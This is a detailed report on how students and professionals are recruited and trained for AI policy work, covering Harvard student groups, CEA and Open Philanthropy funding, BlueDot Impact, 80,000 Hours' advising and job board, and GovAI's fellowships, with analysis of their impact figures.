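The AI Safety Student Team now runs a separate course on policy, the *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*. It lasts eight weeks, with one two-hour meeting a week, a free meal and no homework. Past rounds drew more than 100 applicants, and the team accepted about half. Previous experience in policy helps but isn't necessary, and students have come from the law, business and government schools as well as the college.

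The questions in the AI Safety Student Team's course for spring 2026 included how much progress to expect, whether to pause AI development or seek American dominance, how liability law might encourage caution, and how well export controls on chips have worked. A year earlier, the team had advertised questions about auditing AI systems and building safeguards into hardware, and had not mentioned China. The course has moved towards current debates in Washington, which probably makes it more useful to someone who wants a job there.

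Members hear about further opportunities from several organizations. MIT AI Alignment says it runs a weekend retreat with the Harvard team every semester, where students meet professionals in the field. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Apply now* advertised a ten-week research fellowship with $8,000 and free housing, based in an office near Harvard Yard where fellows share workspace with the student team. The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* recommends starting with the student team's course, then points to paid fellowships such as those of the Institute for Law & AI, whose founders met as Harvard law students.

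### Who pays the organisers

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) once hoped to put full-time staff near the best universities. In *A huge opportunity for impact*, it invited recent graduates to become "Campus Specialists", who would spend two years building a group with an office and paid colleagues. Starting pay in the United States was $66,900 to $80,000, and benefits included guaranteed advice from 80,000 Hours. CEA chose universities because students are still deciding what to do with their lives. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, told CEA that students were at "the critical age for taking on new values and career plans".

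CEA justified the salaries by supposing that a good specialist would produce ten highly engaged graduates a year, each creating an extra $2 million of value annually for 40 years. At a discount rate of 20%, each career is worth about $10 million today, and ten are worth about $100 million. If the valuable work starts a year late, the total falls to about $83 million, close to the $80 million that CEA gave. CEA said the true figure would be several times lower, because some of those students would have found the work anyway. Even $8 million would pay a specialist's salary a hundred times over. But the result depends on the $2 million figure, which CEA took from what it called a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours.

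CEA ended the programme in 2022, and Open Philanthropy became the main source of pay for organisers. Bergal and Zabel, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants, announced support for a wider range of student groups than CEA had funded, including groups about longtermism or rationality. In autumn 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.1 million for 116 organisers, an average of about $27,000. Davies, one of the organisers, called his grant "an hourly wage" because he had given up other jobs to run the AI team. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* gives a total of about $6.8 million for 2022 to 2024.

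In 2024 Open Philanthropy handed the effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and kept the AI safety groups. It stopped paying undergraduates to organise either kind, though graduate students could still apply. CEA now provides mentors through its *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* and separately covers a group's expenses for up to a year at a time. A student who runs a group today is therefore less likely to be paid by a donor than one who did so in 2022.

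Some professionals still work alongside the students. Matt Reardon and Sarah Bluhm founded the Network for EA Support & Training (NEST), which funds and mentors organisers, and Reardon put Harvard on NEST's list of target universities. The *Opportunities Board* on effective altruism's main website advertised a NEST job, in Boston and four other cities, that paid $90,000 to $110,000 a year and included mentoring student organisers and handling events, talks and logistics.

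### BlueDot Impact's free course

BlueDot Impact grew out of courses that effective altruists ran for students in Cambridge, England, and became a nonprofit in 2022. Jamie Bernardi, one of its founders, ran its AI Safety Fundamentals course, completed the Centre for the Governance of AI's winter fellowship in 2024, and then became a research fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to the ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*.

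BlueDot Impact's current governance course, *Frontier AI Governance*, is free and takes about 40 hours, over either six days or six weeks. Each of the six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, then a two-hour video discussion in a small group with a teaching fellow who works in AI governance. The material leans towards American examples, with some on Britain, the European Union and China. People have to apply, but they don't need a technical background or an earlier course. BlueDot doesn't give an acceptance rate on the course page.

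Earlier versions were shorter and harder to enter. One took 25 hours, and BlueDot Impact recommended taking a general course on AI strategy first. Another, the five-day *AI Governance Fast-Track*, was open only to people who had finished an introductory course or its equivalent. Participants could pay what they thought it was worth afterwards.

Graduates join an alumni network that shares news of jobs and fellowships, and they can apply to BlueDot for small project grants or for money to change careers. BlueDot says the course itself does not include a full-time research placement. Its governance course also counts as sufficient background for the *Canadian AI Policy Course*.

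BlueDot reports that it has trained more than 5,000 people and raised $35 million since 2022. That comes to about $7,000 a person, which is probably an upper limit because BlueDot is unlikely to have spent all the money. Whether this is cheap depends on what share of participants enter the field because of a course, which BlueDot doesn't give. Each new worker costs $140,000 if the share is one in 20, and $1.4 million if it is one in 200.

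The published figures don't settle it.

| Figure | Who collected it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 people since 2022 | BlueDot Impact | People trained in any subject, including biosecurity |
| 25 named employers | BlueDot Impact | Places where former participants work, with no headcount |
| 5 mentions among 329 people | Open Philanthropy, 2023 | People who named AI Safety Fundamentals as a top influence on their career |
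| More than 24 papers and policy works | AI Safety Student Team | What its members released from June 2024 until that autumn |
| 8 to 10 people a year | Centre for Effective Altruism | Its own estimate of highly engaged graduates per top campus, including those who would have got there anyway |

BlueDot's list of employers includes Anthropic, RAND, the European Commission, NATO and Britain's AI Security Institute. The list shows that people at such places have found the course worth taking, but not that the course got them there. BlueDot also recruits people who already work in policy, law and national security, so an analyst already at RAND could put it on the list by taking the course in a spare week.

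The student groups' records have the same weakness. *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024), from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, is good evidence that members do serious work, but students who join a research club at Harvard might well have published without it. Georgia Tech says that its AI safety group has placed alumni at Anthropic, RAND, the AI Security Institute and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, but again gives no numbers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wrote in its *Campus Specialist* listing that former full-time organisers had gone to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Forethought Foundation and CEA itself. These are organisers rather than ordinary members, and all three employers belong to the same circle.

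### Are students recruited or taught?

In November 2026, The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, published an investigation that called Harvard an "ideological conversion institute" for effective altruism. Its main claims were that national organisations pay "pretend-students" to attend classes and convert undergraduates, order the pretend-students to take over courses, and reserve jobs for students who adopt the ideology.

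The story about pretend students has little support in CEA's documents. The Salient took several phrases from the Campus Specialist announcement and wrote about the programme in the present tense, four years after CEA closed it. CEA did not ask anyone to attend classes or pose as an undergraduate in either the announcement or the job listing. The Salient also changed the meaning of a line about which "framings" draw the most people to an introductory talk, writing that they draw people to the ideology.

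The claim about courses is better supported. CEA did suggest that ambitious specialists might try to help professors add "EA-aligned content" to popular courses and get the university to adopt a pre-orientation programme. These were suggestions, so "ordered" is wrong, but a university could reasonably object to an outside body paying people to influence its teaching. As the Salient reported, CEA also wrote of "creating highly-engaged EAs".

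The magazine's phrase "six-figure salaries" is accurate for the top half of the range NEST advertised. NEST's two founders gave the Salient different accounts of its work. Bluhm said that NEST provides advice and resources, that students choose their own officers and programming, and that no NEST role involves attending classes. Reardon said that staff might book speakers, arrange food and meet interested students individually, and that he wasn't opposed to their attending classes where they were welcome. His description is closer to the job advertisement. It sounds like the work of a chaplaincy or a political party's youth organiser, and students at the meetings ought to know who employs the staff they meet. Steven Pinker, a faculty adviser to the undergraduate group, told the magazine that he hadn't known of the group's connection to NEST. He also said he would step down if he thought the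 group cared more about longtermism and "AI doomerism" than about effective philanthropy, as by Huml's account it already did in 2022.

The Salient gave no example of a student who lost an opportunity for lack of "absolute fidelity" to the movement. Huml is a counterexample. They told the Crimson that they didn't fully share the group's values but appreciated its money and experts, which they used for a study of lead exposure. Outlook does affect selection later in the route, where the funder preferred "value-aligned" scholarship candidates.

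Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* makes a charge that fits Harvard better, that the movement attracts people with global poverty and then leads them to AI. Arete's syllabus does announce longtermism and AI, so nobody who finishes the course can be surprised by them. But a student who joined in 2022 because of the malaria week would have found little to do afterwards. The separate AI safety groups are more honest in this respect, since their name states the subject. They have a narrower fault. Their policy course presents rival answers on China or on pausing development, but none of its advertised questions is whether catastrophic risk deserves so much attention.

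The best evidence of pressure comes from the organisers' own advice to one another. Trevor Levin, who had helped lead Harvard's university-wide group, recommended weekend retreats early in the semester, with plenty of one-to-one conversation, a "structured vulnerable/emotional thing" and some "moderately charismatic people" who already made decisions by effective altruist principles. He thought retreats could speed up people's commitment as much as a hundredfold. In 2022 Arete students went to one, funded with Open Philanthropy's money, at a venue that charges about $5,000 a night. Levin denied that this was manipulation. He said retreats give people who already half agree the time to act on values they hold, and he compared the cost to what companies spend on recruiting. His answer is fair about the money but less convincing about the method, because a student who has just shared something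 painful with new friends will find it hard to tell them that their argument is wrong.

Members have complained too. Mysoré asked what was effective about spending so much on space, food and socials, and the organisers of the 2022 retreat asked on their feedback form how uncomfortable the spending had made people. When CEA advertised the Campus Specialist job by naming former organisers who had done well, a reader who liked the programme objected that this did not show whether organising had helped them, and that the post was "selling". CEA agreed and promised to edit it. CEA also apologised in the announcement to organisers on its earlier grants, some of whom had feared losing their income and a meaningful career if they missed standards that nobody had explained. The Harvard and MIT AI safety organisers concluded that they had put too much effort into introductory courses and too little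 into engineering and advanced reading for people who had already joined.

Some organisers now want to recruit less aggressively. *Pluralistic EA Stewardship* argues that they should look for people who already care about helping others effectively, and not try to persuade everyone else. NEST, the Salient's main target among current organisations, has a related aim. Reardon and Bluhm say they want organisers who put ideas before careers, and Reardon, in *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop*, hopes to revive the movement's "earnest, empathetic, truth-seeking core". Critics who dislike the movement's ideas may object to this more than to careers advice.

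## 80,000 Hours: advice, job listings and headhunting

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit with about 50 staff that gives free career advice, runs a job board and suggests candidates to employers. One person may therefore use it several times between a first reading group and a job in government. Its staff consider it part of the effective altruism (EA) movement, though its audience is much wider. When the Centre for Effective Altruism advertised for campus organisers, it promised them career advice from 80,000 Hours as a benefit of the job. Everyone else has to apply, and in 2024 there was only about one advice call for every seven applications.

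### From a video to an employer's shortlist

Many people first come across 80,000 Hours through something they watch or read. Its 34-minute video about *AI 2027*, an imagined account of AI overtaking humans within a few years, had 5.1 million views when 80,000 Hours published its review of 2023 to mid-2025. The website had 6.6 million visits in 2024, and the organisation gave away about 32,000 books that year. It also spent $4.8 million on advertisements and sponsored videos over two and a half years. Staff then cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million, after an internal analysis found that the advertisements cost more per promising user than they wanted.

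A viewer who becomes interested in governance can turn to 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, a list of 57 articles, courses, organisations and fellowships that its advisers often recommend. They can then apply for a call with an adviser, who asks them to reflect on their career, talks through what they are unsure about, and recommends next steps or introduces them to someone in the field. 80,000 Hours advertised in May 2026 for advisers who would each take 10 to 12 calls a week. The advisers also approach some people who haven't applied but who they think could contribute to AI safety soon.

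The job board is open to everyone. It lists paid jobs along with fellowships, volunteer work and scholarships, including the Horizon Fellowship in Washington.

Headhunting starts when an employer describes the person it wants. Software then searches a database of more than 16,000 people and a headhunter refines the results, according to *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (De Santis, 2026). As of the 2025 review, 80,000 Hours did not pitch jobs to candidates or assess them, so the employer had to contact the people on the list and interview them itself. A think tank might, for example, contact a policy researcher who had not applied for a job.

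The headhunters tried leaving nearly all of this to software. In April 2025 they launched a version that needed as little as five minutes of human work, where a search had previously taken two to five hours. By the end of the year they had shifted their effort back to searches that people run with AI's help, because staff thought a few excellent lists for the best employers were worth more than many good ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025.

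The 2025 review shows how much the service had grown.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 25 | 14 |
| Average usefulness rating, out of 7 | 5.91 | 5.88 | 6.03 |
| Vacancies on the job board | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.8 |
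| Annual costs | $3.15 million | $6.66 million | $10.38 million |

Applications for 80,000 Hours' advice calls rose more than tenfold in four years, while the number of calls rose less than fivefold. The organisation has since raised its bar for accepting applicants, which reduced the number of calls by about 20%. Callers' ratings hardly changed as the service grew, which is to its credit, but they exclude the applicants who were turned down.

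### Why AI policy came first

80,000 Hours first ranks problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, the movement's usual test. It then rates career paths by how much good they could do soon, how well they prepare someone for later work, and how well they suit that person. It has named AI the most pressing problem since 2016, but it ranked technical safety research above AI governance and policy until August 2024.

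80,000 Hours swapped the two that month. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gave as one reason that many experts had become more excited about "technical AI governance", in which people use technical knowledge to inform and shape policy. An engineer might tell a ministry whether a test it wants to require would detect anything. In 80,000 Hours' view, some of the technical people it would once have sent to a laboratory could now do as much good in a government office.

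The ranking depends heavily on expert opinion because nobody has compared the results of a few hundred policy careers with those of a few hundred research careers. It is also meant for readers in general, and probably doesn't apply to a gifted mathematician who would dislike policy work. In June 2026, the 80,000 Hours website menu still listed AI governance and policy first among AI careers and technical research second.

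In March 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that the whole organisation would put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most economically valuable mental work. The staff thought that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them had expected five years earlier, and that people had a chance to influence the transition before governments settled the laws and norms. Advisers already favoured people interested in AI, so the change affected the website and podcast more, as these had covered many subjects.

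### What it advises in 2026

In a strategy statement of May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) warns of AI systems that seek power for themselves, small groups that use AI to seize extreme power, and biological threats that AI makes worse. It says only a few thousand people work on making advanced AI go well, compared with millions who work on conventional social issues. It wants to reach English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who have unusual ability and are open to impartial altruism. It aims the website mostly at the younger end of this range because young people are more willing to change careers, though it accepts that older people can often contribute sooner.

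Benjamin Todd's book "80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good", a new edition of the organisation's career guide with two added chapters on AI, came out the same month. Qureshi (2026) interviewed Todd about it for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and much of his advice was for people without a technical background. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations that it thinks do valuable work, many said they were short of people in operations, such as managers, accountants and recruiters. Todd said people in communications were needed too, and that there was "still a huge need for people in policy and government". He thought people could move into such jobs within a couple of months, even without a background in AI.

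He wants a wider range of people because he thinks the problem has widened. He still considers loss of control over AI systems the most important and neglected risk. But he compared the coming change to an Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and said that a problem like the concentration of power belongs more to social science and geopolitics than to computer science.

Todd recommends choosing skills by starting from what is valuable now and then asking which parts AI will be slow to take over. He wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because the gap in pay is still large and may take a long time to close. He thinks that student should look for office work that involves managing people, social skill or messy problems. Someone who was already torn between college and a trade now has more reason to choose the trade.

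Todd's claim that people can switch within months is hard to reconcile with what applicants experience. Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, wrote that people with great credentials still get turned down because the jobs often require a particular set of skills and a lot of background knowledge of EA or AI safety, and because an employer that needs more people may not have enough managers to supervise them. Both men could be right if Todd is describing experienced accountants and officials and Barnes is describing recent graduates, and Barnes's account is more relevant to a 22-year-old reader.

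### Counting the people it has placed

80,000 Hours publishes more figures about itself than most organisations on this route, and it has been fairly candid about their limits. Its staff warned that keeping the 2025 review short had made it more positive, because problems are harder to explain briefly. They have since replaced long reviews with shorter half-yearly updates. In September 2026, the latest update listed in *Organisational reviews* covered the end of 2025.

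In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important to their getting involved in the movement, more than named any other factor. When asked about the largest influences on their ability to do good, 34% named 80,000 Hours, second only to personal connections. Like Open Philanthropy's survey, this one missed readers who looked at the movement and decided against it. Its figures also don't measure how many people went on to take jobs in AI governance.

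By the time of the 2025 review, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through its job board in 2024 and 40 who had done so in 2025. It thought the true number might be up to three times as high. Staff later surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 more placements, so the earlier counts clearly missed many people. The new placements nearly match the 182 already counted for 2024 and early 2025, although some may come from other years.

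Forty-five of the organisations gave usable answers about applicant quality. They said about 20.8% of their top candidates had come from the board, but also that more weak candidates were coming from it than in 2024. Organisations that often hire through the board may have been more willing or able to answer, which would make 20.8% too high for employers in general. Some top candidates may also have seen the same vacancy elsewhere.

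Placements on the job board include fellowships. Someone who finds the Horizon Fellowship there counts as a success for 80,000 Hours, and presumably also for Horizon and for the student group that first suggested policy work. All three can fairly claim some credit, but adding up their reported successes would count the same person three times.

### A worked example: 24 placements from 491 searches

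Counterfactual impact is easier to examine for headhunting, because 80,000 Hours has tried to count only the placements in which its search made a difference. From 2023 until the 2025 review, it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 such placements, or about one for every 20 searches.

The figure of 24 is too low, and the other 467 searches should not all be treated as failures. 80,000 Hours ran 98 searches in 2023 and 129 in 2024, which leaves 264 of the 491 in 2025. Many of those 2025 employers can't have finished hiring when 80,000 Hours counted. Other employers may have hired someone from a list without mentioning it, or met a good candidate and hired them for a different job a year later.

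Other errors make it too high. An employer that has just hired someone from a free list is likely to be grateful, and may forget that the candidate would have seen the advertisement anyway. Successes are also easier to remember and report than lists that led to no hire. The review guards against the first error for the 15 most recent cases, where the employer hadn't been considering the candidate and the candidate hadn't applied by another route. But the review also describes these as roles that probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise, which is a much stronger claim, because an employer who had never heard of the candidate might still have hired someone else.

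How much this matters depends on what Bob would have been like. In the table below, each person stays in the job for three years, and the alternatives are invented.

| Without the search, the employer would have... | Gain from one placement | Gain from 24 placements |
|---|---|---|
| left the job empty for all three years | 3 years of work | 72 years |
| found someone equally good six months later | 0.5 years | 12 years |
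| hired someone 90% as good straight away | 0.3 years | 7.2 years |

The top row is ten times the bottom one. Even if 80,000 Hours had missed two placements for every one it knew of, the total would only triple. Better follow-up would therefore help, but less than asking each employer who its second choice was and how close the decision had been.

The table also leaves out what the recruits would have done otherwise. If Alice left a bank, AI governance gets the whole gain in her row. If she left another think tank that does the same work, that think tank now has a vacancy, and the field as a whole may have gained nothing.

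Headhunting takes little enough time that it could still be worthwhile. If all 491 searches had taken five hours, the most that 80,000 Hours gives for a search by hand, each known placement would have taken about 102 hours of work, or two and a half weeks. That excludes the work of building the database and software. Even in the bottom row of the table, the gain is 0.3 years, or about 16 weeks. So the figures support the claim that the lists take little time and sometimes lead to a hire, but they don't show that headhunting added 24 careers to the field.

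Later figures are larger but vaguer. De Santis wrote in August 2026 that headhunting had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025, and that the team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter. "Helped place" is a looser standard than the review used, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. She also wrote that roughly half the people employers hired for these jobs had never been in the database.

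### Has it abandoned the other causes?

The sharpest criticism of the 2025 change came from people who had liked the older organisation. Rocky, a reader who commented on the announcement, agreed that the AI work was valuable but wanted it to have a separate name. Rocky argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building trust and a high place in search results as an adviser on many causes, and that no small new project could replace that quickly. Rocky added that if powerful AI is five years away, as the staff believed, the world needs its experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics at their best now, whether or not those experts believe the forecast.

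A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, and the site didn't convey the urgency they felt. The old articles and the career guide would stay up. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons would still qualify if it helped the world to cope with advanced AI. The staff member also saw less of a break with the past than Rocky did, because 80,000 Hours had called AI the top problem for years.

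The reply is convincing on honesty, because an organisation whose staff believe that one problem outweighs the rest would mislead its readers by presenting a balanced range of causes. It is less convincing on how much would change. 80,000 Hours announced that it would do little or no research into careers outside AI, and a 2023 article on jobs in global health will be a poor guide by 2030 if nobody revises it. Barnes has been blunter, telling job seekers who are unsure when transformative AI will come that they will find more variety on other job boards. Probably Good covers a range of causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers covers animal welfare.

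In *80000 hours pivots to AI*, a self-described young newcomer raised a different complaint. The writer thought the change might be justified but disliked the lack of transparency and consultation. 80,000 Hours doesn't have to consult its readers, but if 59% of people in the 2024 survey said it was important to their joining effective altruism, its staff's decision changes what many future members will encounter first. Those people joined when 80,000 Hours covered more subjects, so the figure may not hold for readers of the new version.

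### The OpenAI listings

The job board had drawn complaints for years because it listed work at the companies that build the most advanced AI. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic described writing to the staff about jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, objecting that some looked like lobbying or engineering support and that nobody warned applicants about the companies' past behaviour. Staff had defended listing even some non-safety jobs there, saying readers could learn a lot and gain a useful reputation.

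By the summer of 2024, several safety researchers had resigned from OpenAI, some saying they no longer trusted it to act responsibly as it approached AGI. The public had also learned that the company had threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise it. A forum member, Raemon, then published *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024). Raemon accepted that a few people might do good inside OpenAI if they understood its politics and had a plan for dealing with them, but argued that a public job board would mostly reach people who had neither that understanding nor a plan.

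Barnes answered within days. He had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, and had already limited its listings to information security and direct safety work. Good security seemed to him worth supporting even at a reckless company, since the world is better off if nobody steals its models. He said a listing was not an endorsement of the employer.

Raemon asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI just labeled ordinary product work "alignment". Barnes replied that he judged teams by their stated purpose and did not expect those descriptions to be plain lies. He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it shifted its goal away from safety. Raemon thought this far too trusting, because OpenAI had already failed to give its safety researchers the computing power it had promised.

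Other readers debated what a listing achieves. One defended the board with the replaceability argument that OpenAI will fill the job anyway, so it is better to have someone who cares about safety in it. But a commenter called Elizabeth pointed out that OpenAI was the best-known AI company in the world, and argued that anyone who needed 80,000 Hours to tell them about its safety jobs was unlikely to be the rare person who could change it from within. The listing might instead reassure someone who was hesitating. Her objection seems to me the hardest to answer for the safety jobs. It is weaker for security jobs, because a good security engineer at a bank may never have thought of applying to an AI company.

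Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that any disclaimer could stop readers from taking a listing as approval, given that 80,000 Hours exists to help people do good. He proposed two separate sections, one for employers the staff were happy to stand behind and one for jobs that merely might be valuable. He said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than 10% of the board's users thought it endorsed the employers. 80,000 Hours could run that survey quickly through its newsletter, which has more than 500,000 subscribers. Habryka, another commenter, disliked treating readers as unsophisticated. He preferred that the staff list whatever they thought best and be willing to criticise employers harshly.

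Barnes changed the wording of the disclaimers that week and again over the following month, and Raemon called the later version an improvement. In August, 80,000 Hours also revised its article on whether to work at frontier AI companies. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, summed up the organization's position as "it's complicated" and said the answer depends on the job and the company. The article itself warns that some of these roles may be extremely harmful and tells readers to be willing to leave.

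The policy Barnes has described since then is narrower than the one critics first attacked. The board does not list jobs that advance AI capabilities at the leading companies. It lists other jobs there only if staff expect them to contribute to safety, and it won't list a job they think is harmful, even if a reader might do less damage in it than the next applicant. Critics still see a contradiction between the organisation's warnings and its listings. In a 2025 discussion, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one critic asked it at least not to show AI company jobs at the top of the board in the week it released a video about the dangers of AI. The same critic suggested marking such jobs as high-risk, or making people go through the article on AI companies to reach them. These changes would take little effort and would help the readers Raemon was worried about without removing the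 listings for everyone else.

### Planning a career around an early date

Advice that depends on when AGI arrives can go wrong if the date is wrong, and 80,000 Hours has given several dates. In its March 2025 announcement on the movement's forum, it called AGI "by 2030" plausible. It told the general public in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that AGI could plausibly arrive within the next decade. Its 2026 strategy statement gives "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner, and explains that the staff chose a conservative date so that the page would not need constant revision. These statements are compatible, but a student who reads only the first may feel much more hurried than one who reads only the last.

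In a simple model, whether a student should start work now or train first depends on how soon AI takes over. Suppose the student can do one unit of good a year starting now, or train for two years and then do two units a year, and that neither option achieves anything more once AI takes over. If that happens in four years, both options produce four units. If it happens in three, starting now produces three units and training produces two. If it happens in ten, starting now produces ten and training produces sixteen.

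A student who skips the training therefore risks losing six units to gain one. If those two dates were the only possibilities, starting now would make sense only for someone more than 86% sure of the early one. Work done just before AI takes over may matter more than ordinary work. If it counted double, the threshold would fall to 75%, still far more confidence than "plausible" implies. The numbers are made up, and some training adds much less than this. An experienced official has a different choice, because more training might add little to their skills.

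Todd's book sets out three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to AI progress stalling for decades. He argues that not everyone needs to bet on the fastest, since a senior official has influence to use now and a new graduate mostly doesn't. He also advises readers to keep moving towards whichever skills are most valuable at the time, rather than look for one permanent answer.

That is a good reply to the charge that 80,000 Hours hurries young people into rash decisions, provided they reach the book. The publicity is more urgent than the book. The introduction to Todd's interview cites researchers who see a 60% chance that AI will be automating AI research by the end of 2028, and warns that the time to influence the future "could be closing fast". A 20-year-old may well see that warning, or the video about *AI 2027*, long before the advice about graduates. Advisers can correct the impression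 on a call, but most people who apply for a call don't get one.

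## The Centre for the Governance of AI and the research fellowship

A research fellowship is much harder to get. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank with offices in London and Washington, received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 fellows for three months each. The fellowship is a common route from an interest in AI policy to a first paid job in it. It is also relevant to a complaint from people in the field that too many programmes train researchers and too few train anyone else.

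### From a university group to a think tank

GovAI grew out of a small research group that Allan Dafoe led at Yale in 2016. The group moved to Oxford and became a centre within the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. It left in 2021, after Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and the centre's status at the university depended on his position there. Ben Garfinkel, who had been in the group since its time at Yale, took over as director.

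GovAI took longer to become fully independent. Garfinkel's *GovAI Annual Report 2021* describes a fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity handles a project's money and legal affairs. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation. It moved its British office from Oxford to central London that April, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff, including people on visiting contracts. Its spending almost doubled to $11.9 million, about 60% of which went on staff costs, including the fellows' pay.

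Effective altruist donors have provided much of GovAI's funding. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support* (2024) records another $400,000 over two years. In 2025 the main donors were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

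GovAI is EA-funded, and Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, sits on its board. But GovAI's account of its mission and history doesn't mention effective altruism. Its selection criteria include a serious interest in an AI governance career, but no particular view about charity or future generations. These criteria are looser than the "value-aligned" standard Open Philanthropy once set for its AI scholarships.

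### Three months in London or Washington

GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers £12,000 for three months of full-time work in the London office, from 18 January to 9 April. GovAI also helps with travel, provides lunch on weekdays and can sponsor a short-term work visa. Each fellow has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or its wider network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a question with their supervisor's help. By the end they might have written a report, a journal article, an opinion piece or a blog post. They also attend weekly seminars, question visiting experts and show one another unfinished work.

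GovAI does not require a degree, though it expects the strongest candidates to have done relevant graduate study, research or policy work. It looks for clear writing, useful expertise, good judgement about which questions matter, and openness to feedback. Candidates first send a written application, and those who pass take an automated test of their reasoning, which lasts about 20 minutes. GovAI then pays a smaller group to do a work test at home, interviews the best of them and checks references. People who applied by the July 2026 deadline could expect an answer in October.

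The number of applicants has grown far faster than the number of places. The figures below come from the 2025 report and GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Applications per place | 28 | 269 | 222 |

The figure of 24 fellows for 2023 comes from GovAI's statement that it had 36 fellows in 2024, 50% more than the year before. Garfinkel's introduction to the 2025 report gives 74 fellows for that year instead of 81, which would mean 243 applications per place. The ratios are approximate because many people apply in one year to start in the next.

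GovAI sees the rise as a sign of growing interest in the field, and says that more mid- and late-career people now apply. Some of that interest is probably shallow, because a paid post with no degree requirement will attract people who apply for almost any job. A well-prepared candidate's chances should therefore be better than one in 222, but it is hard to say how much better without knowing how many applicants GovAI rejects at a glance.

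The first Washington fellowship ran in autumn 2025. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers a $21,000 stipend, but only to people who already have the right to work in the United States. Congressional staffers and think tank researchers may be able to take part part-time for a reduced stipend. GovAI describes the fellowship as bipartisan and lists the conservative Heritage Foundation among the places where its alumni, affiliates and staff have worked.

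In summer 2026, GovAI advertised a longer-term Research Fellow post on effective altruism's *Opportunities Board*, with a London salary of £84,000 to £103,500. The London fellowship pays at a rate of £48,000 a year, about half as much.

The Research Scholar post comes between the two. It is a one-year visiting position that GovAI gave to 15 people in 2025, and it allows more time to finish something substantial. Amelia Michael, who joined that year, compared the cost of building and running a large data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates. She found that the totals were similar, which suggests that American companies have reasons other than cost for building in the Emirates. GovAI also lends some scholars to public bodies, including Britain's technology ministry and the OECD, so that they can see how officials use research.

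### Where the fellows go

GovAI says about 60% of its fellowship alumni are in longer-term AI governance roles a year after they finish. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical AI safety. In 2025, alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places.

The 60% figure comes from earlier, smaller cohorts. When GovAI wrote its report at the start of 2026, nobody who started in 2025 had been out of the fellowship for a year. GovAI planned to host around 100 fellows in 2026, about four times as many as in 2023, and the number of jobs may not have grown as fast.

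In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, in 2024, the average respondent thought the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. A year is a large gain from three months' work, but people can't easily judge what would have happened otherwise, and anyone who gets through the fellowship's selection process already had good prospects.

Three careers give some idea of what the programmes add.

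Claire Dennis finished a master's degree in public affairs at Princeton before joining the ERA Fellowship in Cambridge, England, in 2023. There she co-wrote a report on how the United Nations could help govern AI. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, she then pursued work with the UN and the US government, became a Research Scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. She calls ERA a turning point.

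Jamie Bernardi, the BlueDot co-founder, went from GovAI's winter fellowship to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). He was the first author of a 2024 paper with GovAI researchers on how society can adapt when it can't stop advanced AI from spreading. John Halstead went from Research Scholar to a more permanent post at GovAI and now leads its threat modelling team, which studies how people might use AI to cause serious harm.

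Only Dennis comes close to the typical graduate who finds a profession through a fellowship. Bernardi had already run a well-known AI safety course, and GovAI describes Halstead as having extensive experience of threat modelling and of running research teams. The programmes probably helped these two change jobs within the field, which can be valuable but doesn't bring new people into it.

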